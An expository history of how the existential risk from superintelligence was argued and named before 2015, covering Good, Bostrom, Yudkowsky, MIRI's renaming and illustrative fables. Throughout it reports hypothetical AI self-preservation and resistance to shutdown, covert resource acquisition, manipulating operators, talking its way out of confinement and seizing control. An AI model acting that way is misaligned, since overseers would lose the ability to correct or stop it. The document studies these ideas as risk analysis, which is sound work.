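# How the existential risk from superintelligence was presented to technical and general readers before 2015

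## The claim, the people who made it and the readers they faced

Between 2000 and January 2015, a few writers and small research institutes tried to persuade others that machines smarter than people might end humanity. They wrote papers, blog posts and popular books, gave talks, raised money and looked for well-known supporters. General readers already pictured the danger from films such as *The Terminator*. AI researchers had seen the same films, and many dismissed the idea as science fiction. Advocates therefore had to think about which words, images and examples to use, what to put on a book's cover, and who should speak publicly. The period ends in January 2015, when a conference in Puerto Rico and an open letter brought many AI researchers into the discussion.

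### The argument in outline

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car harms one person, who recovers. A genocide destroys a people for good. The thinning of the ozone layer affects everyone, but humanity can live through it. An existential risk affects everyone and allows no recovery. The bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition therefore covers both extinction and a future in which people survive with nearly all their prospects gone. It excludes a world war followed by recovery, however terrible.

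Bostrom first used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" (quoted in Burden et al., 2023, *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*). He later defined it as any intellect that far outperforms people "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Wikipedia, *Superintelligence*). Both definitions apply regardless of what the intellect is made of. Both also require broad ability, so a program that beats every human at chess but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence.

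The argument that superintelligence is an existential risk has four steps:

1. Human-level AI, meaning AI about as capable as people across most intellectual tasks, is possible.
2. Such a machine could improve itself or design better machines, and so leave human intelligence far behind.
3. The goals of the resulting superintelligence need not match ours.
4. An agent far more capable than people, with other goals, could displace them.

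Step 1 rests on the view that thinking is a kind of computation. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat explains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that if one can write down what a brain does as a series of instructions, a computer can follow them. Some readers were not persuaded even of this. In GBH's *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a self-declared skeptic about the "singularity" (loosely, the moment when machines overtake people) objected that nobody had yet made systems "even a little bit intelligent".

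I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, supplied the classic statement of step 2. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind. He said the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

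In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described fairly concretely how this might start. He began with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would probably cost many times as much, and one with that of the baby Newton would cost a small percentage more. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed the date would be 1978.

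This reasoning makes the loop plausible, but it does not show that the loop would run fast or far, since each improvement might be harder to find than the one before. Good acknowledged part of this difficulty in 1962, when he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as Burden et al. summarise it, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Like step 3, it contradicts the common assumption that a more intelligent being would also have better aims. By intelligence Bostrom meant something like skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a machine could have a great deal of that skill whatever its ends were. In his 2002 example, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device,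 killing the person who asked. (In a better-known version the machine makes paperclips.) The harm comes from programmers giving the machine a goal and leaving out everything else they cared about, not from any malice in the machine.

Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine reason to keep itself running and acquire resources, because doing so helps it achieve more of the goal. That alone could bring it into conflict with people. Whether the machine would win is a separate question, and Bostrom made its victory a condition of his 2002 scenario: "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power to do so". Good had gone into more detail in 1970, in a passage reprinted in Luke Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). Some people had proposed simply switching the machine off. Good answered that it could recommend its own operators,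 recommend good pay for them, select older men who had no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. His story proves nothing, but it illustrates that an off switch is only as reliable as its operators.

Burden et al. point to a weakness in the last two steps. Much of the early reasoning assumes that a superintelligence would maximise expected utility, meaning that it would always pick the action with the best average result by its own measure. Humans, the most generally intelligent beings known, do not obviously behave this way, so a generally intelligent machine might not either.

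The four steps don't set a date or require certainty. Good argued in 1970 that even a small chance deserved attention, because "the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad". The argument therefore combines a modest claim about probability with an extreme one about stakes. This is hard to convey in a sentence or a headline, and listeners tend to hear a prediction of doom.

### Warnings before 1990

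The worry long predates the campaigns about it. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, told the audience of a BBC radio discussion programme that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning Turing gave that year. In it, Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by turning off the power "at strategic moments", but he thought that even then we would, as a species, "feel greatly humbled".

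Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), published in the journal *Science*, he discussed the problem of giving machines the right goals. His evidence was a draughts program that learned from its own games and, after 10 to 20 hours, could beat the man who had programmed it. He argued that such machines act faster than people can follow, so people may not know when to turn them off until it is too late. People should therefore be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want, and not a "colorful imitation" of it. He described a bottle factory, programmed for maximum productivity, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped it. He also complained that many people had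 "pooh-poohed" such dangers because they believed that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody put in.

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI as a research field and one of its most senior researchers, came closest to the later argument, in a text published at the back of a science fiction story. In *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names* (Minsky, 1984), which he later revised considerably, he described the "ultimate risk" as people designing programs that make themselves ever more powerful. He wrote that a slight accident of careless design could be enough for such machines to put "their goals ahead of ours".

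Good had noticed the pattern two decades earlier. The longer quotation in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* shows that, right after the passage on the intelligence explosion, he called it curious that people made the point "so seldom outside of science fiction", and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." Muehlhauser's timeline of new ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, which runs up to 1993 and which he says is incomplete, supports Good's observation. Of its thirteen entries, four open with a play or a work of fiction, and three more are Good's. Turing, Wiener, Good and Minsky each wrote a few pages on the subject in a career spent on other things, and none built a research programme around it.

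Later advocates accused of being cranks could nevertheless cite them in reply. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell did so in 2016, in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They listed all four and noted that, to their knowledge, none had ever claimed that superintelligence was imminent.

Good fits that role less neatly than the others. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, complained that Good "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". Good did not revise his opening claim until 1998, when he wrote in biographical notes for an award ceremony that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction". Nobody read the notes out at the ceremony, and Barrat got them from Good's former assistant. Barrat observes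 that people who quote the famous passage often drop the condition about keeping the machine docile. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction to the subject from the first institute that advocates set up, ends its quotation at "need ever make", before that condition, so it presents Good to newcomers as purely an enthusiast.

### The advocates and their institutes

Organised work began in July 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, its official mission until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's technical term for AI designed to have goals that benefit humanity. The founders set out to build the kind of machine whose dangers they later publicised. The institute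 became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in January 2013. By then it was run by Muehlhauser, who had come to the subject as a blogger.

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's prospects, including existential risks. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician by training, worked there and wrote about AI for both specialists and general readers. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012. The physicist Max Tegmark, Tallinn and several others started the Future of Life Institute in 2014, which organised the Puerto Rico conference a few months later.

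Yudkowsky and Bostrom had both moved among transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human lives and abilities, and Timelines Wiki describes the whole field before 2013 as closely tied to that movement. Rees had kept his distance. In his book *Our Final Century*, as Burden et al. recount, he placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", and compared belief in a coming singularity with belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to carry the faithful up to heaven. Rees still helped to found a centre that took AI risk seriously, which suggests that he was put off more by the people who made the argument than by the argument itself.

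### Four groups of readers

The advocates wanted something different from each group they addressed. From the general public they wanted attention and, in time, political support. The public's idea of AI risk came mostly from films. A commenter on Muehlhauser's timeline suggested adding *The Terminator*, since "this is what most people think of when it comes to AI risk".

AI researchers were the most important readers, because they would build the machines and no safety measure could work unless they adopted it. Their opinion also shaped other people's, since a journalist or philanthropist who wondered whether the danger was real would naturally ask an AI professor.

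Academics in other fields could supply criticism, recruits and respectability, but the subject was difficult for them because it belonged to no department. Bostrom blamed the lack of systematic work on existential risk partly on its "unavoidably interdisciplinary and speculative nature", and partly on people's dislike of thinking about something so depressing. He responded by writing as a philosopher. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a profile of him in The New Yorker, credited him with bringing analytic rigour to ideas from "the margins of academic thought".

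The institutes depended on donors, and Timelines Wiki reports that the main early ones were Tallinn and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal. Both had made their money in technology companies, and they were less likely than a research grant committee to find talk of a world transformed by machines absurd.

A presentation that worked on one group could weaken the case with another. A vivid one, with extinction in the title and a robot on the cover, reaches many people. It also gives technical readers an excuse not to read further, because someone who thinks the claim is about killer robots has no reason to examine the four steps. The Singularity Institute tried to prevent this in a summary of its views, where it promised "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling" and left the "robot rebellion" to science fiction. But stories are hard to do without. Wiener, writing in *Science*, explained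 his point with the Sorcerer's Apprentice and the Monkey's Paw, and Minsky used the same two tales.

Presenting the risk soberly had also failed. In 1970 Good, a distinguished statistician writing nonfiction, claimed no more than that the possibility was worth thinking about. He asked only for an association to consider the matter and a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. Yudkowsky and the Atkinses did not found their institute until thirty years later.

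## Names for the subject

Most technical readers saw the name of an institute, a conference or a field before they saw the argument. Busy people sort unfamiliar claims by such labels, and those who think they recognise the label may never reach the argument's four steps. For the first twelve years of organised work, the label was "singularity". In 1993 the word had stood for something frightening, but after 2005 most people associated it with something much more cheerful.

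### From Vinge to Kurzweil

Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium co-sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it appeared before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology, and that it would speed up progress, partly by creating still more intelligent minds. Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded".

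Readers who learned the word "singularity" from Vinge also learned about the danger. He wrote that the period after the singularity could be "pretty bad", and that human extinction was one possibility, perhaps not even the scariest. He saw no reliable defence. He argued that a machine that thought a million times faster than the people confining it would eventually offer them "helpful advice" that set it free, and that a law against building such machines would only ensure that someone else built them first.

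The word "singularity" already had another sense. Vinge quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, who recalled John von Neumann talking about ever faster technological progress and "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge thought von Neumann was still thinking of ordinary progress, whereas for Vinge "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity".

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, returned to a sense close to von Neumann's. He defined the Singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that human life will be "irreversibly transformed" (quoted in MIT Libraries, *Year 145*, 2011). His evidence was that information technology improves exponentially and at a predictable rate. The book's official website promises a merger of people and machines, an end to pollution, hunger and poverty, and the reversal of ageing. It concedes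 that the threats are considerable but calls the book's view "radically optimistic".

Kurzweil's book became a New York Times bestseller, and its jacket carried praise from senior AI researchers, including Minsky and Raj Reddy, the founding director of Carnegie Mellon's Robotics Institute. The word "singularity" therefore did not put off everyone in the field, but even people who liked it now associated it with Kurzweil.

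The word "singularity" moved further from Vinge's meaning when a new school took it as part of its name. The Los Angeles Times' *Scientists and Google create Singularity University to solve big problems* (2009) reported that Kurzweil and the director of NASA's Ames Research Center were behind the school, with Google as a sponsor. Students would spend nine weeks learning about one another's disciplines and looking for ways to overcome poverty, hunger and pandemics. According to *The Singularity Wars*, a history of these organisations by a supporter of Yudkowsky's institute, some graduates used the word to refer to the summer course, saying "I was at Singularity last week" as one might say "I was at Harvard".

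### Three meanings, and the one the argument needs

Yudkowsky (2007) tried to separate the meanings of "singularity". He found three schools of thought, each with a fairly modest core claim and a much stronger one.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates, according to Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so people underestimate how much is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so one can predict when AI will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart |
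| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | The process runs away like a nuclear chain reaction and soon produces superintelligence | Good, Yudkowsky |

Yudkowsky pointed out that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend the current trend in computer chips to make predictions about 2099, well past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong event-horizon claim is that nobody can make such predictions, while the strong intelligence-explosion claim is that the trend would steepen once machines did the inventing. He complained that people mashed these ideas together into "Singularity paste". He was even more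 annoyed by a fourth meaning, a "geek religion" of nerds who believe that something huge will happen. He thought people invented this meaning after reading a blog post about a newspaper article.

The risk argument depends on the core claim of the intelligence explosion, which is step 2 of the argument, but not on the chain reaction. Machines that improved slowly could also leave people far behind, though people would have more time to notice mistakes. Accelerating change affects when machines might reach human level but has little bearing on what they would do afterwards, so refuting all of Kurzweil's curves would not refute any of the argument's four steps. The strong event-horizon claim would weaken the argument. If nobody can foresee anything about a superintelligence, nobody can foresee that it would protect itself and acquire resources, as Omohundro argued it would.

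### The researcher who answered Kurzweil

In June 2012, Muehlhauser told a story about the institute's name in *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, a post on LessWrong, the web forum through which the institute found many of its supporters. A potential supporter had come across the institute's old website and wanted to know whether its mission was worth caring about. He sent the institute's short summary of its views to an AI researcher and asked whether these people were serious. The researcher saw the word "Singularity" and, apparently without reading the summary, sent back a critique of Kurzweil's curves. The summary contained nothing about accelerating change, and the institute's own researchers tended to be agnostic about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

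The potential supporter had consulted an expert, as a careful donor should, but the expert refuted a claim the institute had not made. One commenter thought the institute could easily fix this by agreeing with the expert about Kurzweil and recommending something better to read. Another replied that the institute could do this only when the supporter got in touch and explained what had happened. Nobody knew how many others had received a similar answer from an expert and never contacted the institute.

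The case is second-hand, and Muehlhauser was guessing that the researcher had not read the summary. A commenter suggested that the researcher might have skimmed it. Its first paragraph described AI that "would snowball, creating a cascade of self-improvements", which could easily sound like Kurzweil to a hurried reader. If he did skim it, a better first paragraph might have helped as much as a new name.

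A friend of Muehlhauser's in Britain never used the word "singularity" when discussing AI risk, because the people he knew thought the idea of a singularity through accelerating change was "a bit mental". A commenter had seen a prestigious academic dismiss the Singularity Institute out of hand because of its name. Another warned that explaining the word's different meanings could make matters worse, because to an outsider it sounded like "internal doctrinal squabbling" among people obsessed with technology curves.

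The institute had helped to create the confusion, and an outsider could reasonably have mistaken it for one of Kurzweil's projects. It had launched its annual conference, the Singularity Summit, with Kurzweil in 2006, and according to *The Singularity Wars* he was on its board in varying capacities until 2010. A commenter there who had consulted the minutes believed that, for most of that time, Kurzweil did not know he was on the board.

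### The proposed names

Muehlhauser offered four alternatives, and readers of the thread added dozens more. Some were jokes, including Cyberdyne Systems, the company that builds the killer machines in the *Terminator* films. The main serious proposals ran into these objections:

| Proposed name | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Describes what the institute does; apparently the favourite | Hollywood, seatbelts or self-driving cars |
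| The I. J. Good Institute | Sounds prestigious | Few people know who Good was; sounds like a charity or a religious group |
| Beneficial Architectures Research | Avoids "AI" | Sounds like research on bridges or earthquakes |
| A.I. Impacts Research | Easy to understand | Vague about its aims; reads like a sentence |
| Institute for Friendly Artificial Intelligence | Uses the institute's own term | Sounds unsophisticated to outsiders |
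| Institute for Machine Ethics | Has a clear meaning in existing research | That research concerns narrow AI; "machine" suggests robots |
| AI Risk Reduction Institute | Direct and informative | A newcomer might wonder why anyone needs it |
| Center for Emerging Technology Safety | Borrows a respectable phrase | Sounds hostile to technology |

The commenters disagreed about "Friendly" because insiders knew it as Yudkowsky's technical term, while outsiders would take it in the everyday sense. One commenter thought outsiders might imagine a project for "making androids to be friends with people", or some kind of therapy. Another thought the everyday reading was an advantage, since it would give a layman a rough but useful idea of the work. The first replied that even many people working on general AI did not see friendliness as a problem, so the word was unlikely to impress them.

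The word "safety" was a problem because people associated it with different things. One commenter argued that names built on safety or friendliness make people who have not thought much about the subject think of Hollywood. This seems plausible, since a centre for safety implies a danger and most newcomers knew dangerous AI only from films. But another commenter pictured parents telling their children to fasten their seatbelts, and a third found the word a bit juvenile without knowing why. Someone else asked who would want to join people worrying about the safety of something that did not exist yet.

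The commenter who mentioned Hollywood wanted a name that suggested advanced technical research, perhaps at a university, and proposed the Center for Advanced AI Research. Someone replied that this might frighten people who were already worried about AI. A name that left out the danger could reassure AI researchers, but it also implied to the public that the institute was building the technology it warned about.

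Nearly all of these objections were insiders' guesses about how outsiders would react. One insider acknowledged that "our simulations of a layman's understanding may be in error", and others agreed that some testing would be wise.

### The case for keeping the old name

Several commenters doubted that the institute should change its name. One called the evidence "mere anecdote" and a new name expensive and risky, and suggested adding a line such as "Pioneering safe-AI research" to the website instead. Another pointed out that people interested in Kurzweil's singularity would naturally come across the institute, and that some of them were clever, comfortable with strange ideas and fond of thinking about the far future. This commenter seemed to remember that one of the staff had arrived this way. A third admitted to having confused Yudkowsky with Kurzweil and thought more highly of the institute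 because Kurzweil had at least built working software.

The old name therefore put off AI researchers and attracted enthusiasts, though nobody in the thread had counted either group. The institute needed researchers to take it seriously, so gaining enthusiasts would hardly have made up for losing researchers.

A harsher critic called the proposed renaming dishonest. He argued that people use a strange name as a quick way to spot a crank, and that the institute wanted to remove this warning sign without changing anything else about itself. He said the name "Center for AI Safety" would be "nothing short of lying", because the center would do nothing about the safety of self-driving cars. Most people who replied treated him as a troll, but one reader thought he had a point that an organisation looks suspicious when it switches to a more euphemistic name.

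One commenter questioned whether the academic who had dismissed the institute because of its name would have thought better of it after reading further, noting that many of the institute's premises seem more far-fetched than the singularity. A better name can only get someone to read the argument, so it helps only with readers whom the argument might persuade. There seem to have been some such readers, since Rees disliked singularity enthusiasts but later helped to found a centre on existential risk.

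### How the institute became MIRI

In the June post Muehlhauser wrote that the institute "almost certainly" would not change its name within a year, but it took a new one seven months later because of a sale. In December Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Singularity Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and its web domain. As part of the sale, the institute agreed to find another name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. Muehlhauser, who had already been considering a change, said in the press release that the meaning of "Singularity" had "broadened" since 2000.

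The institute's work also changed. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), Muehlhauser described its first twelve years as largely movement-building. He wrote that this had produced enough supporters and potential recruits for the institute to spend a much larger share of its money on research. Most of the proceeds from the Summit would go into a separate fund for a "Friendly AI team". A new organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, took over teaching clear thinking. The institute's media director left in January 2013, and MIRI's *March Newsletter* attributed his departure to the sale and to "major changes" in its public communications strategy.

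The critic who expected only a change of appearance was partly wrong, because the institute gave up its best-known public event and began looking for mathematicians. But its mission stayed the same, so sceptics who thought it misguided had no reason to change their minds.

When MIRI announced its choice of name, it said it had carried out market research. Researchers in particular had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". They also warned that an organisation's activities can change, so its name should be very general. MIRI listed models such as the Santa Fe Institute, the Institute for Advanced Study and the AI laboratories at Stanford and MIT. It did not say how many researchers it had asked.

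Most of the naming thread had been about what a stranger would think the institute did, but the researchers were worried about what other people would think of them for working there. One commenter had anticipated this in June, advising Muehlhauser to consider what kind of organisation potential donors and employees would want to brag about at dinner parties. A scientist can mention a Machine Intelligence Research Institute to colleagues without first having to defend the prediction of a singularity.

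*The Singularity Wars* praised MIRI's new name for dropping two taboo words. Its author had worked at a software company where the phrase "artificial intelligence" was forbidden even in internal conversation, although one founder had a master's degree in the subject. The phrase had lost credibility when enthusiasm and funding for AI collapsed, and he thought it had never recovered. "Machine intelligence" was less common and had fewer bad associations. He also saw a drawback in that the name would suit any AI research group, while MIRI was trying to make an intelligence explosion go well and was in no hurry to build intelligent machines.

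### The words in use by 2014

Muehlhauser made the same substitution in his own writing when he renamed his short online book for general readers from *Facing the Singularity* to *Facing the Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser, 2013). In the introduction, he still predicted the most important event in history. On the *Facing the Intelligence Explosion discussion page*, a reader objected that the book was emotional but the term "intelligence explosion" has no emotional appeal. The more precise term was duller, which matters more in a book for the public than in a paper for specialists.

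Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) rejected the word "singularity" in its opening pages. Bostrom wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "almost millenarian" aura of techno-utopian associations. He preferred "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence", and said that the case for taking these prospects seriously need not rest on fitting curves to past growth. This was meant to prevent the interpretation that the researcher in Muehlhauser's story had jumped to. Journalists did not always avoid the word. Pacific Standard's review of the book was headlined *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All* and compared his scenarios to disagreements about the timing of the Rapture.

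"Superintelligence" is easier to define than "singularity" because it refers to a kind of machine rather than a moment in history. A newcomer can ask whether anyone could build one and how it would behave without first accepting a date or a theory of progress. But the word does not imply danger, and newcomers may expect good news, so a writer still has to explain why such a machine might be dangerous.

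Newcomers who hear "AI risk" understand at once that there is something to worry about, and one commenter in the naming thread found "AI Risk Reduction" the most intuitive of the suggested names. But newcomers can't tell from the term how large the risk is, and they could as easily think of a faulty product as of human extinction.

"Friendly AI" fell out of favour even at MIRI, the institute that had coined it. In *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"* (2014), Muehlhauser worried that the term might suggest MIRI was trying to build C-3PO, the robot from *Star Wars*, and that it sounded whimsical for a serious research programme. He considered "AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety" as a replacement, noting that people like being safe and governments like to say that they fund safety. A friend feared that AI researchers would take the new term as an accusation that their own work was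 unsafe. Muehlhauser replied that he had never met with that reaction.

"AI safety" won wide acceptance and then came to cover more, much as the harsh critic of 2012 would have predicted. By June 2015 Soares, MIRI's new director, was calling its subject "long-term AI safety" to distinguish it from the safety of existing systems. *Alignment and safety part one*, a later account of these terms, says that people grouped self-driving cars and questions of fairness under "short-term safety", although the two had little in common. It also criticizes "long-term" for implying that the existential risk was far away. Around the same time, other people worried about existential risk began to use "AI alignment" for the specific problem of keeping a superintelligent system from going rogue.

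## Explaining the danger without killer robots

A better name could get people to open a paper or a book, but they usually still imagined an armed robot that hates people. Readers with that picture ask who would give the machine weapons and why it would turn on us, but the argument's four steps depend on neither weapons nor hatred. Advocates therefore collected stories and comparisons to replace the robot, though most of these cleared up one misunderstanding and caused another.

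### A Terminator and a laptop

*Smarter Than Us* (Armstrong, 2014) is a short e-book that MIRI commissioned for readers without technical knowledge. Its first chapter, "Terminator versus the AI", opens with a story based on the Terminator films. Skynet, the films' military computer, has sent a Terminator back in time to destroy another AI. The Terminator machine-guns a university IT department because "there was a certain image to maintain", and then has only a small laptop left to shoot. IEET, a think tank on the ethics of new technology, reprinted the story.

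In extracts that MIRI posted in *Help us name a short primer on AI risk!*, a LessWrong thread asking for title suggestions, Armstrong presented a laptop as more worrying than the Terminator. He explained that the Terminator frightens us because it resembles the lions, tigers and bears our ancestors feared, but that humans owe their position to their brains much more than to their claws and teeth. He also described how an AI could use intelligence to gain power without any weapons. An AI learning to hold conversations could search vast records of earlier ones, analyse thousands of publications on psychology and never feel embarrassed. Talking to it would be like talking to someone who had spent a year preparing each remark.

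Armstrong (2014) made the same contrast for news readers in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*. He said the Terminator was strong, armoured, implacable and indestructible but lacked the one characteristic that matters, "extreme intelligence".

The story corrects the film's idea of power but not its idea of motive. A reader could finish it picturing a very clever enemy instead of a very strong one. Armstrong addressed motive in later chapters, on alien minds and on how complex and fragile human values are.

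### Paperclips and wishes

Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, from a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI, illustrates how a machine could be dangerous without disliking anyone. In Burden et al.'s retelling, people give a superintelligence the trivial goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It works out that it could make more by turning the Earth and its inhabitants into a paperclip factory, and that its overseers might interfere. Interference would mean fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to stop them. Yudkowsky put the idea in a sentence that other advocates repeated: the AI neither loves nor hates you, but "you are made of atoms it can use for something else".

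Asking the machine for fewer paperclips would not necessarily remove the danger. Suppose people ask it to make one million and then shut down. It can never be completely certain that it has made a million, since it might have miscounted or a gamma ray might have disrupted its hardware. Each recount makes it slightly more certain, so if it values nothing except having made the million, it has a reason to turn the whole planet into a machine for counting paperclips.

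Stories about wishes granted too literally show that the danger is not limited to pointless goals, because the goals in these stories are things people want. Burden et al. imagine a system that solves world hunger by killing people when they become hungry, and one that looks for a cure for cancer through forced experiments. In the blurb for his book, Armstrong warned that AIs will do what we say, "which is not necessarily what we mean". He thought that if a description of our values were correct except for one piece, such as the definition of consciousness, we might end up with roughly 0% of the value we hoped for instead of 99%.

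Yudkowsky (2006) gave a more technical version in a draft of *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a book chapter published in 2008. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed building machines that learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then treat that happiness as their basic reward. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine, once powerful enough, would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing useful things for people, so it passes every test. Once it becomes powerful, it has other ways to produce whatever its classifier counts as a smile. Hibbard replied that one of Yudkowsky's supporting analogies, about an image classifier, did not apply to learning from rewards in general. He had also replaced his proposal with one in which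 people's expressions of agreement reinforce the machine's recognition of happiness.

### Brilliant and stupid at once

Besides sounding silly, the paperclip story seems to need a machine clever enough to remake the world yet foolish enough to misunderstand a simple request. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this more serious objection in *Enlightenment Now* (2018).

The wish stories invite this objection because a genie understands the wish and twists it on purpose. Even Burden et al., who take the risk seriously, write of "wilful misinterpretation". A reader who thinks of a genie will either look for malice or wonder why something so clever can't work out what people meant.

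Advocates replied with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine's skill at reaching goals does not determine which goals it pursues. A paperclip maximiser might understand that its programmers wanted something else, but that would give it no reason to do what they wanted.

Yudkowsky answered the objection by arguing that "the code *is* the AI". No separate AI checks the code and notices that it is not what we meant, though people are tempted to imagine one. Programmers could try to write code that makes the machine do what they mean, but they would then have to get that code right. In Yudkowsky's example of getting it wrong, a machine whose goal is to satisfy its programmers might rewrite their brains so that they are satisfied.

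The reply shows that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but not how likely anyone is to build one. A machine that understands people well might also make it easier to specify what they want. The story did not always remove malice from readers' view of the danger. The economist Bryan Caplan, who discussed the argument with Yudkowsky at Econlib in 2016, found it plausible that some AIs would be "dangerously un-nice", but only because governments would make them so on purpose, which places the malice in the builders rather than the machine.

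### Gorillas and sparrows

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on us than on them. Armstrong used chimpanzees in a 2014 article, where he wrote that human brains are not much bigger than theirs, yet humans have industry and number several billion, while there are a few hundred thousand chimpanzees.

These comparisons are for readers who think of intelligence as a minor, bookish advantage. Yudkowsky complained that the word "intelligence" makes people think of Einstein when they should think of humans as a species. People who think of Einstein, he wrote, expect a gun to beat intelligence, "as if guns had grown on trees". He argued that everyone from the village idiot to Einstein fits into a small dot on a scale that runs from an amoeba to a human. The gorilla comparison also shows that harm doesn't require hatred,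 because people who clear a forest seldom have anything against the gorillas in it.

The comparison with gorillas leaves out that the people who build a superintelligence would choose its goals, or at least try to, whereas gorillas did not design humans. Friendly AI researchers hoped to use this advantage. The comparison also likens what may be a single machine to the whole human species, with its language and accumulated culture.

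*Superintelligence* opens with Bostrom's fable of a flock of sparrows, who stand for the builders of AI. Tired from building nests, the sparrows decide that an owl could help them, and most of them set off to find an owl egg or an abandoned chick. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. An elder answers that finding an egg will be hard enough and taming can wait. The two or three birds who stay behind to work on taming find it very difficult, especially without an owl to practise on, and they worry that the others will return too soon. Bostrom left the story unfinished and dedicated the book to the sparrow who raised the question and his followers.

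The fable is a reply to people who assume that one can build the machine first and learn to control it later. It also partly supports the view of AI researchers who thought it too early to study safety, since the sparrows who try to work out how to control an owl make little progress without one. It illustrates the danger less well than the paperclip example. Bostrom argues that a machine could be deadly without being a natural enemy, but readers know from the first line that the owl is one, because owls eat small birds.

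### Why a chess robot would resist being switched off

Omohundro (2008) gave the argument that supports most of these stories. In March that year he presented it in a ten-minute talk at a conference on general AI in Memphis, and he later posted the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). An earlier speaker had suggested that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines instead of military robots. Omohundro told the audience that even chess robots could be harmful.

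He defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whether it runs on neural networks, logic or anything else. If its goal is to play chess, several other things follow:

- A robot that is off plays no chess, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from turning it off.
- Extra space, time, energy and matter would help it play, so it has a reason to acquire them, whoever gets hurt.
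- A future version with a different goal would play less chess, so it has a reason to protect its present goal.
- Better algorithms would improve all its later games, so it has a reason to improve itself and to work around any barrier in its way.

Simple arithmetic shows why the first of these is hard to avoid. Suppose the robot values only the number of games it plays. If it lets someone switch it off for good, it will play no more games. If it resists, which loses it nothing, and has a probability *p* of staying on to play *n* more games, its expected number of further games is *p* × *n*. That is more than zero for any *p* above zero.

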